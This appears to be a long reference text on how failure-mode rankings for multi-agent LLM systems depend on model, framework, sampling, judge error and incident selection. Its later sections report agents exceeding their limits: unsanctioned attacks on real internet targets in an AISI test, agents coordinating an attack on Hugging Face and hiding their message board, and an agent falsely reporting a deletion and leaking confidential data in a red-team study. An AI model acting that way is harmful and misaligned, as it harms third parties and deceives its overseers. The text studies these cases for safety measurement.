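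### How the ranking changed from CodeLlama to Qwen

CodeLlama's 200 runs received 1,381 failure labels and Qwen's 200 runs received 506, which is 63 percent fewer. If the count for every failure mode had fallen by the same proportion, the ranking would have stayed the same. The table combines the ChatDev and MetaGPT runs and shows the nine most common failure modes with CodeLlama, plus the 12th, stopping too early. The factor k is Qwen's count divided by CodeLlama's (all calculated for this reference).

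| Failure mode | CodeLlama, runs of 200 | Qwen, runs of 200 | k | Rank with CodeLlama | Rank with Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a finished step | 196 | 131 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| Not recognising when to stop | 173 | 97 | 0.56 | 2 | 2 |
| Disobeying the task specification | 170 | 47 | 0.28 | 3 | 5 |
| Drifting off the task | 133 | 9 | 0.07 | 4 | 9 |
| Checking wrongly | 125 | 44 | 0.35 | 5 | 6 |
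| Checking incompletely or not at all | 122 | 67 | 0.55 | 6 | 3 |
| Acting against one's own reasoning | 111 | 36 | 0.32 | 7 | 7 |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 82 | 14 | 0.17 | 8 | 8 |
| Losing conversation history | 69 | 1 | 0.01 | 9 | 13 |
| Stopping too early | 51 | 48 | 0.94 | 12 | 4 |

Drifting off the task fell from 133 runs to 9. Stopping too early fell only from 51 to 48, and it rose from 12th place to 4th because most other failures became much rarer. With CodeLlama, drifting was 2.6 times as common as stopping too early. It would have stayed more common if the two failures' values of k had differed by less than a factor of 2.6, but they differed by a factor of 14.

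The order of the categories changed too. Inter-agent misalignment made up 30 percent of CodeLlama's labels and task verification 22 percent. For Qwen, on the same tasks and the same two frameworks, misalignment fell to 13 percent and verification rose to 31 percent. A team that studied only CodeLlama might decide to work on communication between agents first, whereas the Qwen counts would have supported starting with verification.

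Labeling errors could explain some of the changes in rank. With Qwen, stopping too early occurred in 48 runs, disobeying the task in 47 and checking wrongly in 44. Changing a few labels could reorder all three, and the o1 judge makes more errors than that. The fall in drifting is far too large to be explained by such errors, unless the judge treated the two models' traces very differently. That is possible, since the judge may give an incoherent trace many labels. In ChatDev, the average CodeLlama run received eight of the 14 labels.

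The number of runs labeled as losing conversation history fell from 69 to 1, even though a framework that cuts off the history does so whichever model it runs. The label probably covers more than one cause, because a weak model that forgets the conversation can leave a trace much like that of a framework that deletes it. In this case, a better model could overcome whatever caused most of the labels.

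The labels record only whether a failure occurred in a run, so they can also hide improvement. In ChatDev, both models repeated finished steps in nearly every run, but Qwen may have repeated far fewer steps per run. When a weak model's rates for several failures are all close to 100 percent, their order carries little information because no rate can be much higher than the others.

The two rankings are still fairly similar. Repeating a step and not recognising when to stop ranked first and second for both models. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.72 across the 14 modes (calculated for this reference). Using CodeLlama's ranking to predict Qwen's would have been better than having no ranking, but the prediction would have been most wrong about stopping too early and drifting off the task.

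### The framework decides which ranking changes

Combining the ChatDev and MetaGPT counts hides each system's results. The first three rows of the next table give the number of labels, and the last two give the number of runs out of 100.

| | ChatDev with CodeLlama | ChatDev with Qwen | MetaGPT with CodeLlama | MetaGPT with Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System design | 361 | 230 | 304 | 51 |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 279 | 34 | 139 | 32 |
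| Task verification | 161 | 29 | 137 | 130 |
| Not recognising when to stop | 97 | 94 | 76 | 3 |
| Stopping too early | 25 | 1 | 26 | 47 |

The rate of stopping too early looked stable because two large changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. Early stops fell from 25 runs to 1 in ChatDev and rose from 26 to 47 in MetaGPT. Treating the MetaGPT runs as independent samples gives a 95 percent interval of about 8 to 34 percentage points for the increase (calculated for this reference), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The choice of model made a large difference to this failure in both frameworks, although a value of k close to 1 would suggest that it made none.

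The two categories switch order because of the MetaGPT results. In ChatDev, misalignment remained slightly more common than verification failure with Qwen, at 34 labels to 29. In MetaGPT, the two were almost equal with CodeLlama, at 139 and 137, but with Qwen misalignment fell to 32 while verification failure fell only to 130. The mix of verification failures also changed, with wrong checks falling from 56 runs to 32 and early stops rising by 21.

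The rank correlation between CodeLlama's and Qwen's failures is 0.93 in ChatDev but only 0.45 in MetaGPT (calculated for this reference). Tests with CodeLlama, the weaker model, would have predicted most of Qwen's ranking in ChatDev, but they would have been much less reliable for MetaGPT. In MetaGPT, CodeLlama's three most common failures were repeating steps, disobeying the task and not recognising when to stop, while Qwen's were incomplete checking, stopping too early and repeating steps. A developer with only the CodeLlama results could not have known which framework had the more dependable ranking.

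A better model may stop too early more often because it no longer runs on for too long. MetaGPT failed to recognise when to stop in 76 runs with CodeLlama but only 3 with Qwen, so many more runs could end before the work was done. ChatDev with Qwen fits this explanation, as it still failed to recognise the end in 94 runs and stopped early in one. However, a run can have both faults. ChatDev with CodeLlama had 97 runs with one fault and 25 with the other, so at least 22 of its 100 runs had both.

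A related possibility is that weak agents fail before they reach the point where a later failure could occur. The per-run rate of a failure can be written as

r = e × c

where e is the share of runs that reach the point where the failure could occur, and c is how often it occurs in those runs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weak coder produces a program worth checking in 30 percent of runs and the reviewer wrongly approves 80 percent of those programs. The per-run rate of wrong approval is 24 percent. A better model might produce such a program in 90 percent of runs and wrongly approve 40 percent of them, for a rate of 36 percent. The reviewer has become twice as reliable, but the failure has become more common. Per-run rates alone can't show whether this happened in MetaGPT, because they don't separate e from c.

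The choice of model can also reverse a comparison between frameworks. With GPT-4o, MetaGPT had 1.56 times as many verification failures as ChatDev. Cemri and colleagues suggest that this is because ChatDev has separate phases for testing and review. The results with Qwen fit that explanation, with 130 verification failures labeled in MetaGPT and 29 in ChatDev, a ratio of about 4.5. The results with CodeLlama don't, since ChatDev had more of these failures than MetaGPT (161 to 137). Perhaps a review phase only helps when the model is good enough to review.

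Some changes to a system carry over from one model to another. In the AG2 experiments, a clearer prompt with a verification section raised accuracy by 5 percentage points with GPT-4 and by 4.75 with GPT-4o, but the redesign clearly helped only GPT-4o. Both models had about the same accuracy before the changes, so similar baselines are not enough to predict that a redesign will work equally well for two models.

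### A higher capability score with more failures

More capable models do not always have fewer failures in total, although CodeLlama and Qwen might give the impression that they do. In MetaGPT, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more failures than GPT-4o on the same 100 programming problems, even though it scores about 13 points higher on the ECI. A projection based on that score would probably have given Claude fewer failures than GPT-4o.

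GPT-4o had 39 percent fewer system design faults than Claude and substantially fewer inter-agent misalignment faults. Both models had many verification failures, and GPT-4o had only marginally fewer, so verification made up a larger share of its failures than of Claude's. As in the comparison between CodeLlama and Qwen, the model with fewer failures overall had a much larger advantage in design and coordination than in verification.

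Cemri and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may be better at following instructions or at the social reasoning that agents need to work together. That is plausible, but there are other explanations. The prompts in MetaGPT may suit some models better than others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended reasoning, and the dataset's list of configurations doesn't specify which setting the researchers used. If the ECI score is for Claude with reasoning on and the MetaGPT runs had it off, the 13-point difference overstates Claude's advantage in this experiment. OpenAI made both GPT-4o and the judge, o1, which might affect the judge's labels, although the published agreement figures don't measure this.

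The result shows that a model's ECI score may not be enough to predict even whether failures will go up or down. A projection that assigns each model a single capability score treats the other differences between models as noise, and here the noise was larger than the effect of 13 points. The result covers only one framework and one set of problems, so it doesn't show that GPT-4o is generally the better model for groups of agents.

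### Why pooled shares give more weight to the model that fails most

When a study pools the labels from several models and publishes one share for each failure mode, as MAST does, the weakest model can influence the result out of proportion to its number of runs.

Let n_m be the number of runs with model m, r_im the per-run rate of failure mode i with that model, and L_m the model's average number of labels per run. The pooled label share of mode i is

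S_i = Σ_m n_m r_im / Σ_m n_m L_m

The label share of mode i within model m alone is s_im = r_im / L_m. Substituting r_im = L_m s_im gives

S_i = Σ_m w_m s_im, where w_m = n_m L_m / Σ_j n_j L_j

The pooled share is therefore an average of the models' own shares, weighted by how many of the labels come from each model. If two models have the same number of runs and one fails three times as often, that model gets three times the weight.

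CodeLlama and Qwen each have 200 runs, but CodeLlama averages 6.9 labels a run and Qwen 2.5, so CodeLlama contributes 73 percent of the pooled labels. In that pool, misalignment is more common than verification (25.6 percent to 24.2 percent), as it is for CodeLlama alone. If the two models are given equal weight, verification is more common (26.5 percent to 21.7 percent, calculated for this reference), as it is for Qwen alone. Equal weighting isn't necessarily more correct, but which category is more common depends on a choice of weights that a single pooled percentage doesn't show.

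The problem gets worse as the best model in the sample improves. Suppose researchers add 200 runs of a frontier model that averages half a label per run (an invented figure). It would supply a third of the runs but only 100 of 1,987 labels, or 5 percent. Even if its failures were of completely different kinds, they would hardly change the pooled ranking, though this model is the most relevant to a forecast.

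### How much does this distort MAST's own ranking?

CodeLlama produced 12 percent of the traces in the full dataset. If all the other runs averaged as many labels as Qwen's did, CodeLlama would account for about 27 percent of the labels (calculated for this reference). That is noticeably more than its share of the traces, but most of the labels would still come from other models.

It also doesn't explain why misalignment ranks above verification in MAST as a whole. Misalignment's share is 32.35 percent in the full dataset, but 30 percent for CodeLlama and 13 percent for Qwen, so removing these two open-weight models would raise it. The remaining 1,242 traces include hundreds of runs on mathematics and general knowledge questions, so the tasks may be responsible for the higher share.

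The bias is clearer for some of the rarer failures. Disobeying the assigned role accounts for 1.5 percent of the labels in the full dataset. If the dataset has about 5,000 labels, as the same assumption about Qwen's average implies, roughly 75 are for this failure, and 57 of those come from CodeLlama alone. The published percentage would then mostly describe one small model from 2023, and would be nearly useless for predicting how often GPT-4o, let alone a frontier model, disobeys its role.

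The same failure also lets us estimate the minimum number of labels in the dataset, which the label shares omit. CodeLlama and Qwen together disobeyed their roles in 62 runs. Those 62 labels are at most 1.5 percent of the total, or 1.55 percent allowing for rounding, so the dataset has at least 4,000 labels, or at least 2.4 per run. Since 15.7 percent of all labels are for repeating a finished step, agents repeated one in at least 38 percent of runs (calculated for this reference, assuming that the same labels underlie both published tables). Reading the 15.7 percent as a per-run rate would therefore underestimate how often this happens by a factor of at least 2.4.

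### What reporting rates by model would repair

Replacing pooled label shares with pooled per-run rates would fix that last mistake but not the ranking. Both measures divide the same counts by a single total, either the number of labels or the number of runs, so the failures stay in the same order. The model that fails most would still have the greatest effect on which failure comes first.

The remedy is to publish a separate rate for each model, in each framework and on each set of tasks, with the number of runs. A reader could then calculate k for every failure and see whether the ranking was stable between the tested models. A company could also weight the rates by its own use. If u_m is the share of its runs that use model m, the rate it should expect for failure i, as long as its frameworks and tasks resemble those in the study, is

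r_i = Σ_m u_m r_im

If a company no longer uses CodeLlama, u_m is zero for that model and its failures don't count. A reader can't remove CodeLlama's failures from a pooled percentage without knowing how much the model contributed to it.

Separate rates are less precise because each one comes from fewer runs. Qwen's 48 early stops in 200 runs give a rate of 24 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 18 to 30 percent. Splitting the runs by framework would widen the interval if the two frameworks had similar rates. But their rates were 1 and 47 percent, so the pooled rate describes neither framework, and separate rates are worth the extra sampling error in this case.

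Reporting rates by model makes it much easier to add a new model, though someone still has to run that model to get its rates. Cemri and colleagues have released their traces, labels and labelling software, so another team could run the same 100 problems in ChatDev and MetaGPT with a newer model and compare the results with the published rates. At their average labelling cost of $2.13 per ChatDev trace and $2.45 per MetaGPT trace, labelling the 200 traces with o1 would cost about $460, not counting the cost of running the agents and checking a sample by hand.

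## How does the choice of traces, tasks and incidents bias a ranking?

Even when a study publishes a separate failure rate for each model, those rates depend on which runs it measured. Researchers choose the frameworks, the tasks and the number of runs, and the judge they use makes mistakes. Some of the best-known evidence comes from red teams, who provoke failures on purpose, and from incident reports, which start from something that has already gone wrong, so it isn't based on a sample of runs. Any of this can move a failure up or down a ranking even if the agents' behavior stays the same.

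### Sampling for variety

Cemri and colleagues picked the first five frameworks for MAST by theoretical sampling, which means choosing each new case for what it could add to the researchers' explanation. A second framework much like ChatDev would have added little, even if many people used it. In a representative sample, by contrast, every run in the population of interest has a known chance of selection, so more common systems appear more often.

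The difference matters once someone uses the sample to estimate a rate. Let W_h be the share of real-world runs that use system type h, w_h its share of the sample, and r_h the rate of some failure in that type of system. The sample gives Σ w_h r_h, whereas the true rate is Σ W_h r_h, so the bias is

Σ (w_h − W_h) r_h

This is zero if the shares match or if the failure is equally common in every type of system. In MAST it isn't. AppWorld, in which a supervisor directs agents that each handle one app, often stops too early, perhaps because it has no fixed workflow to show when the job is done. AppWorld supplies only 30 of the 1,642 traces, or just under 2 percent, while AG2 supplies 597, or 36 percent (calculated for this reference). MAST's comparison of the seven frameworks' failure profiles used 30 traces from each, which gives AppWorld a weight of 14 percent. Neither weight reflects how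 many people use agents to manage their email, shopping and music. A company whose agents mostly do that kind of work should probably expect more early stops than the pooled percentages suggest.

A company can reweight the frameworks to match its own use, as it can with models, but reweighting can't account for a type of system that is missing from the data. MAST excludes commercial platforms such as Manus because they may not provide full traces and often don't disclose which model they use. The direction of the resulting bias is hard to guess, because a company may have fixed the most common faults in its own product, or may have given its agents harder jobs and wider access than any benchmark does.

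### The same agents on different tasks

Cemri and colleagues also report how failures vary between benchmarks when the framework is AG2 and the model is GPT-4o. GSM consists of school mathematics problems, MMLU of exam questions on many subjects, and OlympiadBench of competition problems. The figures are average failure labels per run, and the totals were calculated for this reference.

| Benchmark | System design | Inter-agent misalignment | Task verification | Total |
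|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM | 0.53 | 1.33 | 0.37 | 2.23 |
| MMLU | 1.06 | 1.01 | 0.60 | 2.67 |
| OlympiadBench | 1.19 | 1.21 | 0.67 | 3.07 |

On GSM, misalignment is 2.5 times as common as system design faults. On MMLU, system design faults are slightly more common, and on OlympiadBench the two are almost equal. A researcher who tested only MMLU would rank system design first, but replacing 6 percent of the MMLU questions with GSM problems would make misalignment equally common (calculated for this reference). Verification failures are the least common on all three benchmarks, though they were the most common when MetaGPT wrote programs with Qwen.

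The exact numbers are doubtful for two reasons. Cemri and colleagues write that GSM led to far fewer misalignment failures than the other benchmarks, but their table shows more on GSM. Their list of configurations also gives other models for some of these tasks: GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for GSM and GPT-4o-mini for MMLU. The GSM figures could come from the team's separate experiments with GPT-4o, but the list has no GPT-4o runs on MMLU. If the list is right, part of the difference between benchmarks comes from the models. The text and the table agree that the failure profile on GSM differs from the other two, so the task probably matters, but it's unclear which category of failure GSM problems make more common.

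The wording of a task also affects which failures a judge can find. The team asked ChatDev for a standard Wordle game with a daily five-letter word, and ChatDev wrote a program that used a fixed list of words. Whether that disobeys the request is debatable, because the request didn't rule out a list. When the team then explicitly asked for a game without a fixed word bank, ChatDev used a fixed list again, which clearly disobeyed the request. A benchmark with detailed requirements gives agents more ways to break them, so it may produce more labels for disobeying the task than one with vague requirements, even if the agents are equally careful on both.

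### Small samples and "fatal" failures

The claim that some failure modes are "fatal" is based on very few runs. Cemri and colleagues publish only percentages, but the group sizes can be inferred from them. In ChatDev, the percentages are all multiples of 10 for successful runs and multiples of 5 for failed runs, which fits 10 successes and 20 failures. In MetaGPT, values such as 8.3 and 33.3 fit 12 successes, and values such as 5.6 and 27.8 fit 18 failures. That makes 30 runs for each system, the same number whose results people checked by hand.

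The two examples of fatal failures are not recognising when to stop, which appeared in 4 of the 38 failed runs, and information withholding, which appeared in 2. Neither appeared in the 22 successful runs. If the failures had no connection with the outcome, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.29 for the first and 0.53 for the second (two-sided Fisher's exact tests, calculated for this reference), far above the conventional threshold of 0.05. This doesn't show that the failures are harmless, because with twice as many runs and the same proportions, the first probability would fall to about 0.03.

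Losing the conversation history, restarting the conversation and stopping too early also appeared only in failed runs. Together, the five modes account for 12 labels, all in failed runs. Chance alone would put all 12 among the failures about 0.2 percent of the time if they came from 12 different runs, and about 15 percent of the time if they came from the same four runs (calculated for this reference). The published percentages are compatible with either case. Both figures overstate the evidence, because the five modes were chosen for appearing only in failed runs.

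The table can mislead if it is read as showing which failures cause runs to fail. Disobeying the task specification appeared in 27 percent of successful runs and 21 percent of failed ones, but ignoring the requirements presumably doesn't help. The order of the failures also depends on whether the sample includes successes. Across all 60 runs, disobeying the task and checking wrongly are tied at 14 runs each. Checking wrongly is more common among failed runs (10 versus 8), while disobeying the task is more common among successful ones (6 versus 4). A study that collects only failed runs, as many do, can therefore produce a different ranking from one that collects everything, although the counts here are too small to support any of these three rankings.

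### How to put an interval on a rank

Researchers often publish an interval for a rate, but seldom for a rank. A method for doing this comes from work on leaderboards, which rank language models by their benchmark scores. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, compare every pair of models and count the differences that are statistically significant. The same approach works for failure modes. With M modes, the interval for mode j runs from

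1 + (number of modes significantly more common than j)

to

M − (number of modes significantly less common than j)

Ranking MAST's 14 failure modes means comparing each with the other 13, and so many comparisons will produce some false differences by chance. Neuhof and Benjamini use Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence for each comparison when there are many.

This table, calculated for this reference, applies the method to the 100 runs of MetaGPT with Qwen. The published counts don't show how often two failures occurred in the same run, so the calculation assumes they never did, which makes the intervals as wide as possible.

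| Failure mode | Runs of 100 | Observed rank | 95% interval for the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking incompletely or not at all | 51 | 1 | 1 to 4 |
| Stopping too early | 47 | 2 | 1 to 4 |
| Repeating a finished step | 35 | 3 | 1 to 4 |
| Checking wrongly | 32 | 4 | 1 to 5 |
| Acting against one's own reasoning | 16 | 5 | 3 to 8 |

The data separate a leading group of about four failures from the rest but don't establish the order within that group. ChatDev, with the same number of runs and the same model, has much narrower rank intervals for its most common failures. Repeating a step occurred in 96 runs and not recognising when to stop in 94, while the next failure occurred in only 35, so the top two each have a rank interval of 1 to 2.

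Separating the top two failures in MetaGPT, at 51 and 47 percent, could take about 2,350 runs on the same pessimistic assumption. That would hardly be worth doing unless the order affected a decision. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has released optstop, a tool for allocating test runs more efficiently. It continues an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops it where the estimates are precise or stable enough. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest setting a margin in advance and treating two items as equivalent if they differ by less than that. For failures, a margin in expected harm would make more sense than one in frequency.

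Each interval in the table applies to a single failure mode chosen before looking at the results. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) distinguishes this from a guarantee for all the ranks at once, which requires testing every pair together. With 14 failure modes, there are 91 pairs to test, compared with 13 for a single mode. A developer who works on whichever failure ranks first needs intervals that hold for all the ranks at once, because that failure may rank first partly by chance.

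A common way to estimate the uncertainty in a ranking is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data and records how the ranks vary. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) tested this method in simulations. Bootstrap intervals contained the true rank 98 percent of the time when no models were tied, but only 66 percent when some were. Intervals from pairwise tests reached 98 percent even with ties. Rare failure modes are often nearly tied. For example, four of the 14 modes did not occur at all in MetaGPT with Qwen. The bootstrap would therefore be least reliable at the bottom of the ranking.

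### What counts as one observation

The width of an interval also depends on what the researcher wants to generalise to. Neuhof and Benjamini analysed the answers of 15 models to MMLU questions from 57 subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 ways of wording the prompt. When they treated every answer as a separate observation, giving 570,000 per model, each model's rank was almost certain. When they treated each subject as one observation, to find out how the models would rank on new subjects, the intervals overlapped and three models could have been in fourth place. The intervals were narrow again when they used prompts as the observations, so the models' order varied much more between subjects than between prompts.

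Treating each trace as an observation shows only how a failure ranking might change with more runs of the same frameworks on the same tasks. Extrapolation concerns untested frameworks and tasks, and for that purpose MAST has seven frameworks, or 18 configurations, not 1,642 independent observations. The intervals in the MetaGPT table are similarly limited in scope because they describe only MetaGPT with Qwen on one set of problems.

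*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* gives a method for predicting a rank on a new task. The method calculates a rank interval for each tested task, sorts the lower and upper ends separately, and takes a value near the extreme of each. The resulting range contains the new rank with a guaranteed probability if the new task comes from the same distribution as the tested ones. The guarantee is weak when there are few tasks. If the seven frameworks in MAST were treated as the tasks and each had a 95 percent interval, the method could guarantee a probability of at most 70 percent, and a 90 percent guarantee would need 39 frameworks (calculated for this reference). Even with 39, the guarantee would not cover a frontier system, because it doesn't come from the same distribution as ChatDev and MetaGPT.

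### What the judge's errors do to rare failures

Three measures of the o1 judge's agreement with human experts also let us estimate how often it reports a failure that isn't there. When given worked examples, the judge found 77 percent of the failures, and 83.3 percent of the failures it reported were real. It matched the experts on 94 percent of its judgements, each of which is a decision about whether one failure mode is present in one trace.

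Let π be the share of judgements in which the failure was really present, taking the human labels as the truth. The judge finds 0.77π and misses 0.23π. For every 83.3 correct labels there are 16.7 false ones, so false labels make up 0.154π. Misses and false labels together account for the 6 percent of judgements that didn't match:

0.23π + 0.154π = 0.06, so π ≈ 0.156

False labels are then about 2.4 percent of all judgements. Dividing by the 84.4 percent of judgements in which the failure was absent gives a false-positive rate of about 2.9 percent (calculated for this reference). The same values give a kappa of about 0.77, matching the figure Cemri and colleagues report.

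If the judge makes errors at the same rate for every failure mode, a mode with true rate r will have a measured rate of

a = 0.77r + 0.029(1 − r)

A failure present in 1 percent of runs would be labelled in about 3.6 percent, and nearly four-fifths of those labels would be false. A failure that never happened would be labelled in 2.9 percent of runs, and one present in 2 percent would be labelled in 4.3 percent. Common failures would be undercounted, so a true rate of 40 percent would appear as 33 percent. If the error rates were the same for two failures, they wouldn't reverse the failures' expected order, but they would shrink the gap between them by about a quarter and add noise. Telling a true rate of 1 percent from one of 2 percent would take over 5,000 labelled traces, about three times as many as MAST contains (calculated for this reference, treating the two sets of labels as independent).

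However, the error rates almost certainly differ between labels. At a false-positive rate of 2.9 percent, o1 would have wrongly reported information withholding in about 11 of the 400 runs with CodeLlama and Qwen. It reported it in only 2, so its false-positive rate for that label must be lower than average, at least on those traces. If its average error is the same there as in the validation set, its rate for some other labels must be higher. As an invented example, suppose two failures each occur in 1 percent of runs, and the judge's false-positive rate is 0.5 percent for one and 6 percent for the other. They would be reported in 1.3 and 6.7 percent of runs, and a reader would conclude that the second was five times as common.

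Correcting for this would require a separate error rate for each failure mode, and the validation set is probably too small to provide one. The team released 21 traces that experts had labelled during the agreement studies. If the validation set came from those, it had at most 294 judgements and about seven false labels, spread over 14 modes. Cemri and colleagues also found correlations of up to 0.63 between some modes, and they warn that an automated judge may confuse failures with similar symptoms. Such confusion moves labels from one mode to another, which can change their order.

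### Red-team studies have no base rate

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) describes a two-week study in which twenty AI researchers tried to break a group of agents. The six agents named in the setup ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal assistants. Four used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. They had email accounts, long-term memory, a chat server for talking to people and other agents, and the ability to run any command on their own virtual machines. The researchers identified at least ten significant security breaches, and the paper presents eleven case studies.

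Several of these failures have no counterpart in MAST. One agent refused a direct request for a confidential number in an email but disclosed it when the same person asked for the whole email. Another agreed to delete a message that someone wanted kept secret, disabled its owner's email program in the attempt, and reported success although the message was still on the mail provider's server. The lists differ partly because Shapira and colleagues left out general weaknesses of language models, such as inventing facts, and counted a fault only if it could affect the safety or security of real users. MAST's most common failure, repeating a finished step, comes up in their study mainly in a case where researchers tried to trap agents in endless loops.

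Shapira and colleagues state that they did not aim to estimate failure rates. They also describe five cases in which agents resisted, for instance by refusing to help fake the sender of an email. The paper covers only some of the failed attempts and doesn't count how many the researchers made, so its cases don't show that attacks succeeded in 11 of 16 attempts. The researchers could also change their approach whenever an agent refused. To use invented numbers, if each attempt has a 5 percent chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is 64 percent. A successful attack is therefore weak evidence of how likely the next request is to cause harm.

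The study shows that these failures can occur in a realistic environment, with models that were recent at the time. It can't establish which model was safer, because the Kimi and Claude agents had different owners and faced different challenges. It also provides little evidence about agents left to work alone, because people initiated most of the actions and the software for scheduling independent work often malfunctioned.

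### Ten runs in 122

AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026 is unusual because it gives the total number of runs. AISI tested seven models on a difficult cybersecurity challenge in simulated networks. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

Ten in 122 is 8.2 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 4.5 to 14 percent if the runs were independent (calculated for this reference). The runs weren't independent, because some agents found and reused accounts and other material that an earlier agent had left online, and most of the 19 recorded actions belonged to one sustained line of activity. If this dependence made the 122 runs only as informative as 61 independent ones, the interval would be about 3.6 to 18 percent.

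The average also combines models with very different failure rates. Two of the actions came from a single run with GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 from Anthropic's Mythos 5. This implies that the actions occurred in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent) with Mythos 5, 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 44 with the other five models. One very capable model supplied nearly all of the failures here, just as a weak model can dominate pooled failure labels. The overall rate of 8.2 percent would have been higher or lower if AISI had divided its runs differently among the models.

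None of these rates applies directly to ordinary use. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure what the models could do. In some runs, an error in the instructions also made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the intended scope. The error can't be the whole explanation, because agents behaved the same way in some runs with correct instructions. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts.

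The choice of exercise also introduces a selection effect. AISI counted these 122 runs because an alert had revealed a problem in one of them. An institute that runs many evaluations and reports in detail on the one that went wrong will publish a higher rate than its evaluations have on average. AISI says it is auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour, and those results would better show how exceptional this exercise was.

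Where a test starts can matter more than the model's general tendencies. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Anthropic later restarted the episode from a particular point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of these replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. The 83 percent is a conditional rate for an agent that has already reached that point, whereas the 21 percent counts any unsanctioned action in a run from the beginning. A ranking that mixed the two would place replayed failures far too high. Replays are still useful for comparing models, because every model faces the same situation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a separate investigation at AISI, used simulated versions of the evaluation and found similar problems in models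 from other developers, though they were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

### Which incidents become known

Incident lists add another selection step, because someone has to notice a failure and decide to publish it. If a failure occurs N times and each occurrence has a probability d of becoming public, the expected number of reports is N × d. Suppose failure A occurs 1,000 times a month and 1 in 1,000 cases becomes public, while failure B occurs five times and four cases become public (invented numbers). There will be one report of A and four of B, although A is 200 times as common. More harmful failures are often more likely to become public, so incident lists are better evidence of severity than of frequency. But failures that are hard to notice can have a very low d even when they are serious. For instance, OpenAI at first did not detect its agents' attack on Hugging Face, even though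 it cleared away the message board they were using to coordinate it.

Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses three cases he chose for their prominence: the Hugging Face attack, the AISI incident, and an espionage campaign in which human hackers divided their work into harmless-looking pieces for Claude agents. Two happened during cybersecurity tests with weakened safeguards. The sample therefore has plenty of unauthorised coordination and no examples of agents doing routine office work badly. Anderson draws lessons about how such failures arise, which doesn't require a representative sample, and he warns against treating collusion as the only danger. He also points out that developers publish very few evaluations of groups of agents, so there is little systematic data to check the impression that incidents give.

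Developers could supply some of the missing denominators from their own records. After its alert, AISI used automated tools and expert readers to search the transcripts of all 122 runs, which let it calculate a failure rate for each model from what began as one discovered failure. A company that finds a failure in deployment could likewise search a random sample of comparable runs and publish how many it examined, including those without failures.

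## Do coordination failures disappear as models improve?

Researchers can track how a failure changes as models improve by using a model ladder, a set of increasingly capable models tested in the same framework, on the same tasks and under the same scoring. Incident reports and pooled failure counts can't show this change. Researchers published several ladders in 2026. Some begin with models small enough to run on a laptop, and one ends with Anthropic's Mythos 5, but none covers the whole range or includes Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The ladders also measure different things, so their results can't be joined into a single curve.

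### Repeating a call that has just failed

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested the smallest models covered here, six with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, each working alone. When an agent's tool call fails, most frameworks add the call and its error message to the transcript and ask the model to continue, on the assumption that it will try something else. Gumaan measured the effect of this record in a simulated office with twelve tools for files, contacts, calendars and messages. Every model faced the same prepared mistakes, because larger models' own mistakes would have been rarer and harder.

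The table gives each model's probability of choosing the failed call when the other options are the correct call and two other wrong ones. The last column gives the share of cases in which the model would repeat the failed call word for word if it always picked its most likely next token. Before the failure, that share was zero for every model.

| Model | Parameters | Probability before the failure | Probability after the failure | Exact repeats after the failure |
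|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.14 billion | 0.14 | 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.36 billion | 0.12 | 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.49 billion | 0.01 | 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.60 billion | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.71 billion | 0.05 | 0.48 | 27% |

Showing the models that the call had failed made every one of them more likely to repeat it. Within the SmolLM2 family, the problem shrank with each increase in size. Across families, size was a poor predictor, since the largest SmolLM2 model was more likely to repeat the call than a Qwen3 model with about a third as many parameters.

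Gumaan splits the change into two parts:

log p(after) − log p(before) = copying + meaning

Here p is the probability of writing the failed call. Copying is the effect of having the call's text in the transcript, which Gumaan measured by replacing the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. Meaning is the further effect of the error message, and it would be negative if the message discouraged a repeat. Copying accounted for 83 percent of the total. Across the three SmolLM2 models, copying fell with model size from 21.7 to 16.1 to 11.7 (in natural-log units). Meaning stayed at 2.2, 2.5 and 2.2, so the larger models made no better use of the error message.

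A straight line fitted to the six models' results against the logarithm of model size suggests that the effect would vanish at 37.6 billion parameters. Gumaan reports this estimate but rejects it. Leaving out one model at a time gives estimates from 20 to 79 billion, all more than ten times the size of the largest model tested. Even if the line were right, agents of that size might still repeat themselves, but the record of a failure would no longer make a repeat more likely.

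The framework also had a large effect on how often the model repeated failed calls. When Qwen2.5-0.5B worked freely on 24 office tasks, 31 percent of its failed calls were exact repeats of an earlier failure. Deleting each failed call from the transcript raised this share to 80 percent, because the model was then back in the situation that had produced the mistake and always made its most likely choice. Blocking the exact text of earlier failures lowered the share to 8 percent. The model's task success rate stayed at 42 percent with the block, so repetition was not what kept it from solving the remaining tasks.

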